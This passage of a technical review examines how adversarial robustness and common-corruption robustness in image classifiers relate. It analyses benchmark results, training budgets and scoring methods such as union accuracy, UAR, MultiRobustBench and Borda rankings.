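If the half-space picture is roughly right, training that moves the boundary away from the images should help against both attacks and noise. Ford and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10-C. A selection of their results, averaged over the five severities:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change |
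|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | +29.1 |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | +23.5 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | +8.2 |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | −6.9 |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | −15.2 |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | −17.7 |
| All types tested | 76.3% | 80.9% | +4.6 |

The gains under noise support the argument, but the losses under fog and contrast show that distance to the boundary isn't the only thing that matters.

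Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish in ImageNet pictures, some with adversarial training and some without. They divided each network's accuracy under ten common perturbations by its clean accuracy. This ratio averaged 0.85 for the ordinary network and 0.84 or 0.85 for each of the four adversarially trained ones.

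That average combines large gains and losses. With PGD training, the score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 under Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 under blur. It fell from 0.87 to 0.75 under reduced contrast, from 0.94 to 0.87 under changed brightness and from 0.89 to 0.81 under shifts. Laugros and colleagues included only one kind of noise and one kind of blur to avoid overlap. Counting noise three times and blur four times in their results, as ImageNet-C does, raises the PGD-trained network's average to 0.88 and lowers the ordinary network's to 0.83. Adversarial training then shows a clear benefit, so "independent" describes this particular list of perturbations more than the networks.

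They have stronger evidence that training on common perturbations barely improves adversarial robustness. A network trained on all ten perturbations averaged 0.97 on them, but its score under a white-box PGD attack rose only from 0.00 to 0.01. Zhang and colleagues' noise-trained network similarly scored 0.0% under AutoAttack. Ford and colleagues, however, found that noise training gives some protection against small attacks. These results are compatible if noise training moves the decision boundary a little, but not beyond the usual attack budgets.

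Noise tests can still reveal a failed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had merely hidden the gradient from attackers, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A defence that doesn't improve accuracy under noise is therefore suspect, although the digit network shows that a model can gain real robustness to small attacks without that improvement.

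### Coarse and fine image detail

Fog has a low spatial frequency, meaning that it varies slowly across a picture, whereas much of noise is high-frequency and varies from pixel to pixel. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, proposed that adversarial training and noise training both make a network rely less on fine detail and more on coarse patterns. This would help when a corruption damages the detail and hurt when it changes the coarse patterns.

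To test this, they added noise with a fixed l_2 length of 8 to CIFAR-10 images and varied only its frequency. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained and noise-trained networks. With high-frequency noise, those two did far better. Since the noise always had the same length, its size can't account for these differences, so the result is good evidence for the explanation.

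Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency perturbations, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog also has a structure that random noise with the same frequencies lacks.

### The effect of the training budget

Many earlier comparisons used networks trained for the highest robustness to adversarial attacks. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) varied the perturbation budget used in training. Their ResNet-18 with standard training had 74.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training raised this to 82.7% at an l_inf budget of 1/255 but lowered it to 73.8% at the usual 8/255. The best l_2 training used a budget of 0.1 and reached 83.4%, even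 though the corruptions have l_2 norms about ten times that size.

The half-space formula may explain why such a small budget can be enough. Under noise of 0.08, moving a flat boundary from a distance of 0.05 to 0.10 cuts the error rate from 27% to 11%. Moving it from 0.25 to 0.50 removes less than 0.1 points, because hardly any errors are left. Clean accuracy keeps falling as the training budget grows, which also lowers accuracy on corrupted images.

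Kireev and colleagues also explain why training on attacks can work better than training on noise. Noise training lowers the average loss on a sphere around each image but doesn't guarantee low loss inside it. When every training image had noise of 0.05, the network's loss was lowest almost exactly at that level and higher for cleaner images. Adding noise to only half of the images largely solved the problem and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, though part of that score comes from noise types that resemble the training noise.

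The training budget explains part of the disagreement between studies. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that l_inf adversarial training can strongly reduce robustness to common corruptions, especially fog and contrast. Kireev and colleagues point out that this study used existing ImageNet models without adjusting the budget. But on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, their own tuned l_inf training raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 47.7%, and l_2 training to 48.4%. The large benefit on CIFAR-10 therefore may not extend to bigger images. The budget can't explain why, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues found a gain of 4.6 points while Kireev and colleagues, who used a smaller network and different training settings, found a small loss.

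Small perturbation budgets may matter beyond common corruptions. Earlier work found that when a network relies on misleading correlations in its training data, adversarial training makes it less robust to new data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) identifies exceptions at smaller budgets.

### Correlations across models

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) looked for a shared property by measuring adversarial and corruption robustness in many trained models. The two had a correlation of 0.65 in a narrow pool similar to the one in an earlier study, but the correlation was not significant (p = 0.84) in the paper's full, much more diverse collection. A likely reason is that models in a diverse collection also differ in architecture and training data, which can improve corruption accuracy without protecting against attacks.

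*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports a similar separation between corruption and adversarial robustness within one design. It narrowed an internal layer of vision transformers step by step and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. Corruption accuracy fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in line with clean accuracy, while adversarial robustness was low throughout. The paper presents this as evidence that vulnerability to attacks is not just a lack of capacity. The result is weaker evidence that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated, because adversarial robustness started low and had little room to fall.

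The experiments support a partial link between worst-case and average-case robustness. Training that moves the decision boundary away from clean images helps against attacks, noise and most blurs, but it also lowers clean accuracy and makes networks more sensitive to fog and contrast. The overall correlation can be positive, negative or near zero, depending on how many corruptions of each kind the test includes, how large the training budget was and which models are compared.

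### Measures between the average and the worst case

Average accuracy can miss a small but dangerous set of perturbations, while robust accuracy gives a single rare failure the same weight as constant failure. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connect the two with a measure that has an adjustable setting q. For one image x with label y, a model h, a non-negative loss ℓ and perturbations δ drawn from a distribution μ, it is

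R_q = ( average over δ of ℓ(h(x + δ), y)^q )^(1/q)

A model's score is the average of R_q over the test images. At q = 1, R_q is the average loss under random perturbations. As q grows, the largest losses dominate, and in the limit R_q is the largest loss in the set. This q is unrelated to the norm that limits perturbation size.

Suppose the loss on an image is 0.1 for 99% of perturbations and 10 for the other 1%. Then R_q is 0.20 at q = 1, 6.31 at q = 10 and 9.55 at q = 100, close to the worst case of 10.

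Rice and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks under perturbations drawn uniformly from an l_inf ball of radius 0.03. Lower losses are better:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random perturbations | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

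The adversarially trained network is worst at q = 1, second at q = 10 and best from q = 100 on. A test at only the two extremes would show that the order changes, but not at which values of q.

For large q, R_q is hard to estimate because random draws rarely hit the perturbations that dominate it. For the ordinary network at q = 1,000, 500 random draws gave an estimate of 1.216, far below the 4.991 in the table. The table's figure comes from path sampling, which starts with ordinary random perturbations, gradually shifts towards those with higher losses and takes the geometric mean of the losses of the sampled perturbations. Path sampling requires many passes through the network for every image, so training on R_q takes a lot of computation.

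Even q = 1,000 can be far from the worst case in 3,072 dimensions. If the highest losses occur in a fraction 10^-1000 of the ball, taking the 1,000th root reduces their contribution to a tenth of their value. This may partly explain why the attack found a loss of 18.142 on the ordinary network.

R_q also measures loss instead of accuracy. Rice and colleagues need a smooth loss to link R_q to the worst case, because a count of errors could miss isolated failures that have zero probability. But loss depends on confidence, so a developer can change R_q by rescaling a network's output scores without changing its decisions. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) also argues that q is hard to choose because it has no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting model.

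An alternative that is easier to interpret sets a tolerated failure rate ρ. An image passes if the model classifies it correctly under at least a share 1 − ρ of random perturbations, and the score is the share of images that pass. Accepting one failure in 100 means setting ρ to 0.01. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with noise of up to 0.03, 89.8% of the images that the ordinary network classified correctly passed at this setting, compared with 98.0% for the PGD-trained network. AutoAttack still fooled the ordinary network on every image, so the perturbations it found must be much rarer than one in 100 for most images. Lowering ρ far enough to include them would take an impractical number of random draws.

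A third measure, conditional value at risk, averages the loss over the worst fraction ρ of random perturbations. Training on it puts more weight on rare failures than ordinary noise training does. A network that Zhang and colleagues trained this way had 33.5% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but 0.0% under the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack.

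## Scoring a model against several attack types

Attacking a model in several norms, such as l_1, l_2 and l_inf, gives a separate robust accuracy for each. Ranking models requires one number, so the tester must again choose between the average and the worst case.

### Mean, lowest and union accuracy

Write a_p for the robust accuracy under attack type p. Then

mean accuracy = the average of a_p over all types

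lowest accuracy = the smallest a_p

union accuracy = the share of test images that survive every type

Mean accuracy is the expected accuracy when each image faces one attack type, chosen uniformly at random. Lowest accuracy applies to an attacker who must choose one type for the whole test set, and union accuracy to one who can choose a different type for each image. "Union" refers to the union of the norm balls available to the attacker. The images counted as correct are the intersection of the sets that survive each attack type.

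Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy:

1. An image that survives every type also survives type p, whichever type p is, so the union survivors are a subset of the survivors of p.
2. A subset can't have more members than the whole set, so union accuracy is at most a_p for every p, including the smallest.

It can be much lower, as an example with ten images shows:

| | Survive l_1 | Survive l_2 | Survive l_inf | Mean | Lowest | Union |
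|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | images 1–5 | images 1–8 | images 1–6 | 63.3% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | images 1–6 | images 3–10 | images 5–10 | 66.7% | 60% | 20% |

Model B has both the higher mean accuracy across the three attacks and the higher lowest accuracy under any single attack. But different attacks make it misclassify different images, and it classifies only images 5 and 6 correctly under all three. Model A's failures overlap, so its union accuracy equals its lowest single-attack accuracy.

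A model's accuracies under each attack type don't determine its union accuracy, but they bound it from above and below. If c is clean accuracy and a_p is accuracy under type p, that type breaks a share c − a_p of the images. The union accuracy for three types is therefore at least a_1 + a_2 + a_inf − 2c, with equality when no two types break the same image.

A tester who needs only the accuracy against the union of attacks can save computation by running each attack only on the examples that the earlier attacks failed to break, as AutoAttack does with its four methods. The tester then has no separate accuracy for each attack and can't tell which norm caused the errors.

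### Measured accuracies in three norms

*Adversarial Frontiers* gives AutoAttack results for 20 CIFAR-10 models at the usual budgets of 12, 0.5 and 8/255. Five of them show how much the choice of score matters:

| Training | l_1 | l_2 | l_inf | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_inf (Wang) | 11.3% | 71.1% | 67.8% | 50.1% | 11.3% |
| l_1 (Jiang) | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% | 49.9% | 35.5% |
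| l_2 (Rade) | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% | 54.8% | 43.1% |
| l_inf (Rade) | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% | 42.9% | 5.3% |
| all three norms | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% | 45.2% | 35.5% |

The first model comes from a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues on adversarial training with images from diffusion models, and the second from a 2023 paper by Jiang and colleagues on stable l_1 training. Wang's model has a mean accuracy 0.2 points higher than Jiang's, but its lowest accuracy is 24 points lower. It suits a user who expects only l_inf attacks, but not one who expects l_1 attacks.

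Wang's lead on the mean is 5 outcomes in 3,000 (1,000 images under each of three norms), which is too small to be meaningful. It also disappears under a stronger attack. The largest ensembles in *Adversarial Frontiers* lower Wang's mean to 49.5% and leave Jiang's at 49.9%, while the 24-point difference barely changes.

Neither model has a published union accuracy. Wang's can be at most 11.3% and Jiang's at most 35.5%.

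Rade's two models have the same ResNet-18 architecture, so they allow a cleaner comparison of training norms. The l_2 version scores 13.5 points lower than the other under l_inf attack, but 37.8 points higher under l_1 and 11.4 higher under l_2. It also scores higher in every norm than the model in the last row, which comes from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* by Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) and was trained against all three attacks. This model and the l_2 version differ in more than the training norm, so the result doesn't show that joint training is useless, but a new multi-norm method should at least be compared with good l_2 training.

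*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), which presents a testing framework, gives a smaller estimate of the weakness of l_inf-trained models. For ten models from RobustBench's l_inf ranking, accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under each model's worst norm than under l_inf. The abstract calls this the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the results section gives 11.2 points for that gap. Among the l_inf-trained CIFAR-10 models in *Adversarial Frontiers*, excluding one with no robustness, the average drop from l_inf to l_1 is about 50 points. The l_1 tests probably explain most of the disagreement. Talluri used a single l_1 attack with budgets of at most 10, while the AutoAttack test in *Adversarial Frontiers* combined four methods and had a budget of 12. The 23.5-point figure is therefore likely a large underestimate.

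### Accuracy relative to a specialised model

A plain mean gives a point of l_1 accuracy the same weight as a point of l_2 accuracy, although one may be much harder to gain. Among the 20 CIFAR-10 models, the best accuracies are 52.0% for l_1, 77.1% for l_2 and 67.8% for l_inf. If we divide each accuracy by the best one for its norm and then average, Wang's model scores 71.3 and Jiang's 77.7. Rade's l_2 model still leads, with 82.6.

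Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a score of this kind for attacks that the developer did not train on. They compare the tested model with specialised networks, all of one architecture, that had adversarial training on the attack in question. For an attack A at six strengths, the unforeseen-attack score is

UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's six accuracies) / (sum of the specialised accuracies)

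The specialised accuracy at each strength is the best that any of these networks reached, including networks trained at other strengths. Suppose the results are:

| Strength | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised network | 85% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| Tested model | 80% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The sums are 360 and 180, so the score is 50. The model would have looked nearly as good as the specialised network if tested only at strength 1, and worthless if tested only at strength 6.

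Kang and colleagues chose the six strengths so that the specialised accuracies for each attack would resemble those for l_inf. The full score, mUAR, averages UAR over six attacks, each optimised against the model: l_1, elastic warping, changes to an image's JPEG coefficients, fog, snow and a striped noise pattern. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes.

They trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A selection of the results, with l_2 budgets converted to the 0 to 1 scale:

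| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR, l_inf | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l_inf, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l_inf, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l_2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Raising the l_inf training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the l_inf score by 17 points but made the network worse on the other attacks. Training on l_2 transferred better to other attacks, as it did with Rade's models.

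Kaufmann and colleagues later revised this benchmark. *Position* (2024), a paper on defences that adapt to new attacks, cites their work and notes that most research on unforeseen attacks still concerns imperceptible changes, although an attacker may be free to make visible ones.

The competitiveness ratio of Dai and colleagues divides at every single strength before it averages. With acc(h, P) for the accuracy of model h under attack P, and acc*(P) for the best accuracy that any model could reach, the two versions are

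average ratio = 100 × the average over P of acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

worst-case ratio = 100 × the smallest acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

In the example with six strengths, the average ratio is 38 instead of 50, and the worst-case ratio is 0. The average is lower because the failures at strengths 5 and 6 now count as much as the success at strength 1.

Dai and colleagues criticise mUAR for weighting all attack types equally when some are harder than others. The criticism seems overstated, since UAR already divides by the specialised accuracy within each type. The real difference is in the weight given to strong attacks. When they tried a version that divides only after averaging, the top three models stayed in the same order.

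Their objection to plain union accuracy is better founded. If no known model can resist one of the attacks, every model's union accuracy is near zero, and the score reflects little about performance on the other attacks. Dividing by acc* corrects for this, but a useless model can then get a high ratio. For example, a model with 8% accuracy gets a ratio of 80 if the specialised network has 10%.

The denominator is also an estimate. Dai and colleagues use the average of three ResNet-18 networks trained on each attack. A larger network could score above 100, and a poor training run raises every tested model's score on that attack. The specialised networks serve as the baseline, as AlexNet does in the mean corruption error.

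### Results of MultiRobustBench

Dai and colleagues scored 16 CIFAR-10 models in this way under nine attack types, each at 20 strengths. Besides attacks limited by the three norms, they used small shifts of pixels, elastic warping, recolouring, two attacks on JPEG coefficients, and an attack limited by LPIPS. LPIPS is a distance between a network's internal features for two images, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than norms do. Including clean images, the tests covered 181 conditions per model.

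A wide network by Madaan and colleagues had the best average ratio, 67.76. It was trained on all three norms with extra data, which covered only 16 of the 181 conditions. A network by Rebuffi and colleagues came second with 65.44, after training on l_2 attacks alone with a million synthetic images.

The network with the best worst-case ratio, 3.30, was trained on LPIPS attacks with a penalty that keeps its outputs similar for different attacked versions of an image. The three networks with the best worst-case ratios rank fourth to sixth on the average ratio and have the lowest clean accuracies in the benchmark, all near 72%.

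The top model's worst-case ratio of 3.30 means that under at least one attack, it classified at most 3.3% of images correctly. The second and third models score 3.04 and 2.47. A classifier that always predicts the same class, such as "frog", would score at least 10, three times the top model's ratio. The benchmark's rules exclude such a classifier because its gradient is zero, but the comparison shows that all three models have practically failed and that their order means little.

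Changes that raised the average ratio often failed to raise the worst-case ratio. In separate experiments on networks trained with LPIPS attacks, adding a million synthetic images raised the average ratio to 69.14 but left the worst-case ratio about the same. Longer training raised the average ratio and lowered the worst-case one. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally did better than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on both ratios, although larger networks usually do better against a single known attack.

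### How one attack can decide the worst case

Each condition contributes about 0.6% of the average ratio, but a single condition can determine the worst-case ratio. It is therefore important to know which attack that condition used and how strong it was.

Elastic warping is the most likely candidate for the attack behind the 3.30, though Dai and colleagues don't name it. The best average ratio that any of the 16 models reached on elastic attacks alone was 38.48, compared with 50.35 for the attack that shifts pixels. In the experiment with longer training, the worst-case ratio fell for elastic attacks and generally rose for the other eight types, so elastic attacks caused the overall decline. They also dominated the overall trend in the experiment with synthetic images. Adding elastic attacks to the training hardly changed the curves, so unfamiliarity can't be the only cause. However, the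 training experiments used different networks from the leaderboard.

Extreme attack strengths probably matter as well. The tests go up to 30 in l_1, 2.5 in l_2 and 0.1 in l_inf, about 2.5, 5 and 3 times the usual budgets. Most models in the benchmark were trained at or below the usual budgets. Dividing by acc* doesn't remove this disadvantage, because the specialised network was trained for the extreme strength and the tested model wasn't.

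A simple check is to recompute the worst-case ratio leaving out one attack type at a time, and again with the strengths capped at the usual budgets. If the ranking stays the same in both cases, it doesn't depend on one unusual test. The benchmark's website lets users choose the attack types for their own scores, but the official ranking stays fixed.

Dai and colleagues also measure sudden losses of robustness directly, using a stability constant. They compare a training attack with each test attack that is nearly as hard, judged by the error of the specialised networks, and divide the change in accuracy by the difference in difficulty. The constant is the largest result, and lower is better. Rebuffi's l_2 network has a constant of 458, against 1,901 for Madaan's network and 4,947 for the leader in the worst case. A single pair of attacks can produce a huge constant if they are almost equally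 hard, because the denominator is then tiny. Like the worst-case ratio, the constant should be reported with the names of the attacks that produced it.

### Several changes to one image

Under union accuracy, the attacker makes one type of change to each image. A composite attacker applies several changes to the same image, one after another. With two attacks A and B and an image x, a union attacker can submit A(x) or B(x), and a composite attacker can submit B(A(x)) or A(B(x)).

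If "no change" is an allowed choice for each attack, the composite attacker can do everything the union attacker can, so accuracy under composition is at most the union accuracy for the same attacks. Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly as long as some score stays above 0, and the image's score is 1.0. A rotation can lower the score by up to 0.6 and an l_inf attack by up to 0.7. The classifier still labels the image correctly under either attack alone, but if the effects add up, the score falls to −0.3 and the label is wrong.

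The order of the attacks can matter too. If an attacker changes a pixel by 8/255 and then raises the contrast by a quarter, the change grows to 10/255. In the reverse order it stays at 8/255.

CARBEN, the composition benchmark by Hsiung and colleagues, combines a rotation, an l_inf attack and four colour changes. These six operations have 720 possible orders. The benchmark uses a single strength for each operation.

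Dai and colleagues, who share a co-author with CARBEN, consider it a poor measure of robustness to several attacks. A hue or brightness change has one setting for the whole picture, whereas the recolouring and pixel-shifting attacks in their own benchmark have far more settings to optimise. They found these attacks much stronger and less visible. Their objection to CARBEN's choice of components is fair, but it doesn't apply to testing compositions of attacks, which their own benchmark leaves out. Tramèr and Boneh's results suggest that this omission can be serious. Their mixtures of l_inf attacks with rotations and shifts lowered a digit classifier's accuracy by 21 points more than the separate attacks did.

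Combining attacks also makes it less safe to assume that an image keeps its label. People may still recognise a picture after a rotation or a loss of contrast, but not after both. A benchmark of combined attacks therefore needs to check that people can recognise the combined images, even if each attack has passed that check on its own.

### Training against several norms

Tramèr and Boneh's MAX method trains on whichever attack is worst for each image, while their AVG method trains on all the attacked versions. With three norms, either method takes about three times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

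Maini and colleagues found that both could leave a network strong in one norm and weak in another. Their alternative, multi steepest descent, merges the three attacks into one:

1. From the current perturbation, compute three candidates. Each takes a step suited to one norm and projects the result onto that norm's ball.
2. Calculate the loss for each candidate.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and start the next step from it.

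The attack can therefore start with l_1 steps and switch to l_inf steps, which separate attacks can't do. Maini and colleagues reported a union accuracy of 47.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6% for the simpler methods. On handwritten digits, the figures were 58.4% and 42.1%.

The CIFAR-10 figure now looks too high. *Adversarial Frontiers* reports 35.5% accuracy under l_inf attack for the model by Maini and colleagues, and the model's union accuracy can't exceed that. The l_inf budget was slightly larger than in the original test, 0.031 instead of 0.03, but this is unlikely to explain the 11-point gap. If both tests used the same network, the original attacks missed many successful perturbations.

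Brief fine-tuning can also improve an existing model. Croce and Hein fine-tuned their large CIFAR-10 network on l_1 and l_inf attacks, which raised the lowest of its three accuracies from 8.1% to 54.3%. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest of the three, so its upper limit rose by the same amount.

Recent work tries to avoid forcing one set of weights to handle every norm. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, start from one network trained on l_1 attacks, with weights θ_1, and one trained on l_inf attacks, with weights θ_2. They connect the two by a curve of networks:

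φ(t) = (1 − t)² θ_1 + 2t(1 − t) ω + t² θ_2

Here t runs from 0 to 1, and training adjusts only ω, which bends the curve. Networks near either end resist that end's attack best, while some in between do better against l_2 attacks. Zhang and Wang take four networks from the curve, one specialised for clean images and one for each of the three norms. They copy three layers from each into a combined model, where a small router picks one of the four versions of each copied layer for every input. The other layers are shared.

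They compared this model with multi steepest descent (MSD) and with ERMC, an earlier method that uses a single network from such a curve. AutoAttack gave these results:

| Dataset and method | Clean | l_1 | l_2 | l_inf | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MSD | 54.72% | 24.85% | 33.16% | 17.63% | 15.21% |
| CIFAR-100, ERMC | 55.65% | 17.42% | 35.90% | 18.32% | 15.86% |
| CIFAR-100, CurveMoE | 58.34% | 28.40% | 36.48% | 19.71% | 18.23% |
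| ImageNet-100, MSD | 69.90% | 62.10% | 49.80% | 38.20% | 35.84% |
| ImageNet-100, ERMC | 67.22% | 42.18% | 50.68% | 40.46% | 37.52% |
| ImageNet-100, CurveMoE | 73.58% | 67.62% | 54.34% | 41.96% | 39.65% |

In every row, the union accuracy is only 1.5 to 2.9 points below the lowest accuracy. Given the separate accuracies, the last model's union accuracy could be anywhere from 16.8% to 42.0%, so the measured 39.65% means that the attacks mostly break the same images. For models trained on several norms, the lowest accuracy may often be a good estimate of the union, but it can rank models with similar scores in the wrong order. On CIFAR-100, MSD is 0.2 points ahead of ERMC on the lowest accuracy but 0.65 points behind on the union.

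The attack budgets determine which norm limits a model's union score. The ImageNet-100 tests use budgets of 75 for l_1, 2 for l_2 and 4/255 for l_inf, and every model in the table does worst, or nearly worst, under l_inf. With an l_1 budget of 255, l_1 might well become the hardest norm, which would lower the union scores.

A further test by Zhang and Wang casts doubt on their reported gains. They designed an l_inf attack that steers the router towards the layers specialised in l_1 and makes those layers fail. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 14.58% under this attack, compared with 19.71% under AutoAttack. If the lower figure applies to the whole model at the usual budget, the model's union accuracy is at most 14.58%, below the reported scores of both older methods. On ImageNet-100, the corresponding limit would be 38.18%, reducing the lead over ERMC from 2.1 points to at most 0.7.

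The same test shows how relying on AutoAttack can lead to choosing the wrong design. When Zhang and Wang allowed more one-sided specialists into the ImageNet-100 model, its l_inf accuracy rose from 41.96% to 47.53% under AutoAttack but fell from 38.18% to 15.67% under the attack on the router.

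## Combining adversarial and corruption scores in one ranking

Union accuracy merges several attacks into one score. It suits attacks because an attacker picks the worst perturbation for each image, but it does not extend naturally to corruptions such as snow, which no attacker chooses. Anyone who ranks models on both has to decide how many points of corruption accuracy are worth one point of accuracy under attack.

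Researchers could postpone deciding how to combine adversarial and corruption scores as long as they studied the two separately. According to *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, separate lines of research on attacks, corruptions and other proxies for unfamiliar data led to different recommendations, which nobody had compared under the same conditions on real data. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tests models on clean images, attacks under three norms and corruptions in one experiment, and summarises the results in three scores.

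### The three scores on a small example

The study's 1,440 classifiers come from 80 designs, each pairing a pretrained network with one of two training losses. The researchers fine-tuned every design on six datasets under three protocols: updating the whole network for 50 passes through the training data, updating it for 5 passes, and training only a new final layer for 50 passes (linear probing). They ranked the designs separately for each protocol, using 30 accuracies per design, one for each combination of dataset and perturbation type.

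The sum score adds up the 30 accuracies:

S(i) = sum of a_i(d, z) over all datasets d and types z

Its maximum is 30, and dividing it by 30 gives the mean accuracy.

The Borda score comes from voting theory. Each combination of dataset and type is a voter that ranks the designs by accuracy. With m_v for the worst rank that voter v gives,

B(i) = sum of m_v − rank_v(i) over all 30 voters

Without ties, a design gets one point from each voter for every other design it beats, so the maximum is 30 × 79 = 2,370.

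The mean absolute correlation describes a group of designs instead of ranking them. For each pair of types, the researchers compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are opposite. They then average the absolute values over the ten pairs.

Here is an invented example with one dataset and three models:

| | Clean | l_1 | l_2 | l_inf | Common | Sum | Borda, A and B only | Borda, all three |
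|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 60% | 50% | 65% | 2.95 | 3 | 6 |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 50% | 42% | 74% | 2.86 | 2 | 7 |
| Model C | 85% | 5% | 20% | 10% | 70% | 1.90 | – | 2 |

Without C, A wins the three attack votes and B wins the other two, so A leads by 3 to 2. When C is added, it ranks last under every attack but between B and A on clean and corrupted images. B now gains two points on A with each of its two wins, while A still gains only one point on B with each of its three. B overtakes A by 7 to 6, although neither model has changed. C is worse than B on all five types, so nobody would have a reason to choose it.

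Clean and corrupted images produce the same order, and the three attacks share a different one, so four pairs of types have a correlation of 1. The other six pairs combine an attack with clean or corrupted images and have a correlation of −0.5. The mean absolute correlation is (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.70.

### Rankings after long and short fine-tuning

After 50 passes of full fine-tuning, the sum and Borda rankings largely agree. The same four designs lead both, and no design's rank differs by more than 21 places. ConvNeXt (base), a convolutional network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes and fine-tuned with the TRADES loss, is first in both. Its sum of 19.79 out of 30 is a mean accuracy of 66%, and its 2,281 Borda points mean it beat about 76 of the other 79 designs in an average vote.

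With less training, the two scores diverge:

| Design | Protocol | Sum | Rank by sum | Borda | Rank by Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, TRADES (the winner above) | 5 passes | 5.78 | 6 | 906 | 57 |
| Swin transformer, TRADES | 5 passes | 7.27 | 2 | 1,340 | 13 |
| Vision transformer with CLIP pretraining, adversarial training | 5 passes | 0.74 | 72 | 1,327 | 14 |
| EfficientNet-B0, TRADES | linear probing | 0.54 | 77 | 1,387 | 10 |

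The Swin transformer and the vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method that learns from images and their captions, are next to each other in the Borda ranking, although their mean accuracies are 24% and 2.5% respectively.

The datasets have between 21 and 196 classes, so random guessing would average about 1.8% accuracy. That corresponds to a sum of 0.55, almost exactly EfficientNet's score. EfficientNet probably ranked tenth because its output no longer depended on the image, like that of the classifier that always answers "frog". Its few correct answers would then stay correct under every attack, while an accurate classifier without any robustness drops to 0% and ranks below it in all three attack votes.

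In the study's table of best designs, EfficientNet ranks first and second among small networks under linear probing. A MobileNetV3 ranks third, with a sum of 3.83, about four times the top design's.

How serious this problem is depends on how ties are scored. Read literally, the Borda formula gives a design only one point for beating a group of designs tied at 0%, however large the group. EfficientNet could hardly have collected 1,387 points that way, so the software probably gave a point for each design in the group.

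The sum has the opposite weakness. A design with 67% accuracy on clean and corrupted images and 0% under every attack would score 12 × 0.67 = 8.0, enough for third place under linear probing. The ConvNeXt's sixth place after five passes may reflect a similar imbalance.

The choice of score therefore affects one of the study's main conclusions, that robust pretraining (adversarial training on ImageNet before fine-tuning) is clearly best when training is limited. Under linear probing, the top eight designs by Borda all had robust pretraining, compared with three of the top ten by sum. For a user who expects attacks, the Borda ranking is probably more useful, provided they first remove the designs that perform no better than chance.

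### Correlation between perturbation types

After long fine-tuning, clean accuracy correlates most with accuracy on common corruptions and least with l_1 accuracy. This is plausible because neither clean images nor common corruptions involve a search against the model. Clean and corruption accuracy therefore often rank models in nearly the same order.

Across all 80 designs, the mean absolute correlation is 0.795. It is highest for hybrids of convolution and attention (0.871), followed by attention-based networks (0.816) and convolutional networks (0.740). *A Guide to Robust Generalization* interprets high values as a sign of uniform robustness and describes the hybrids as promising.

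Dropping the minus signs makes this interpretation unsafe. In the example with three models, the mean correlation is 0.70 without signs but 0.10 with them. If only A and B are in the group, every correlation is 1 or −1, so the score is a perfect 1.00 even though the attacks and the other types rank the two models in opposite orders. Among all 80 designs, most correlations are probably positive, since the average is so high. The signs would matter for medium-sized networks on the pet photographs, where the value is 0.436.

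Small groups are also more likely to show high correlations by chance. One of the study's pretraining categories has only four designs, from two networks and two losses. Two random orderings of four items have an average absolute correlation of 0.5, compared with about 0.09 for 80 items. The category's correlation of 1.000 on land-use images is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks.

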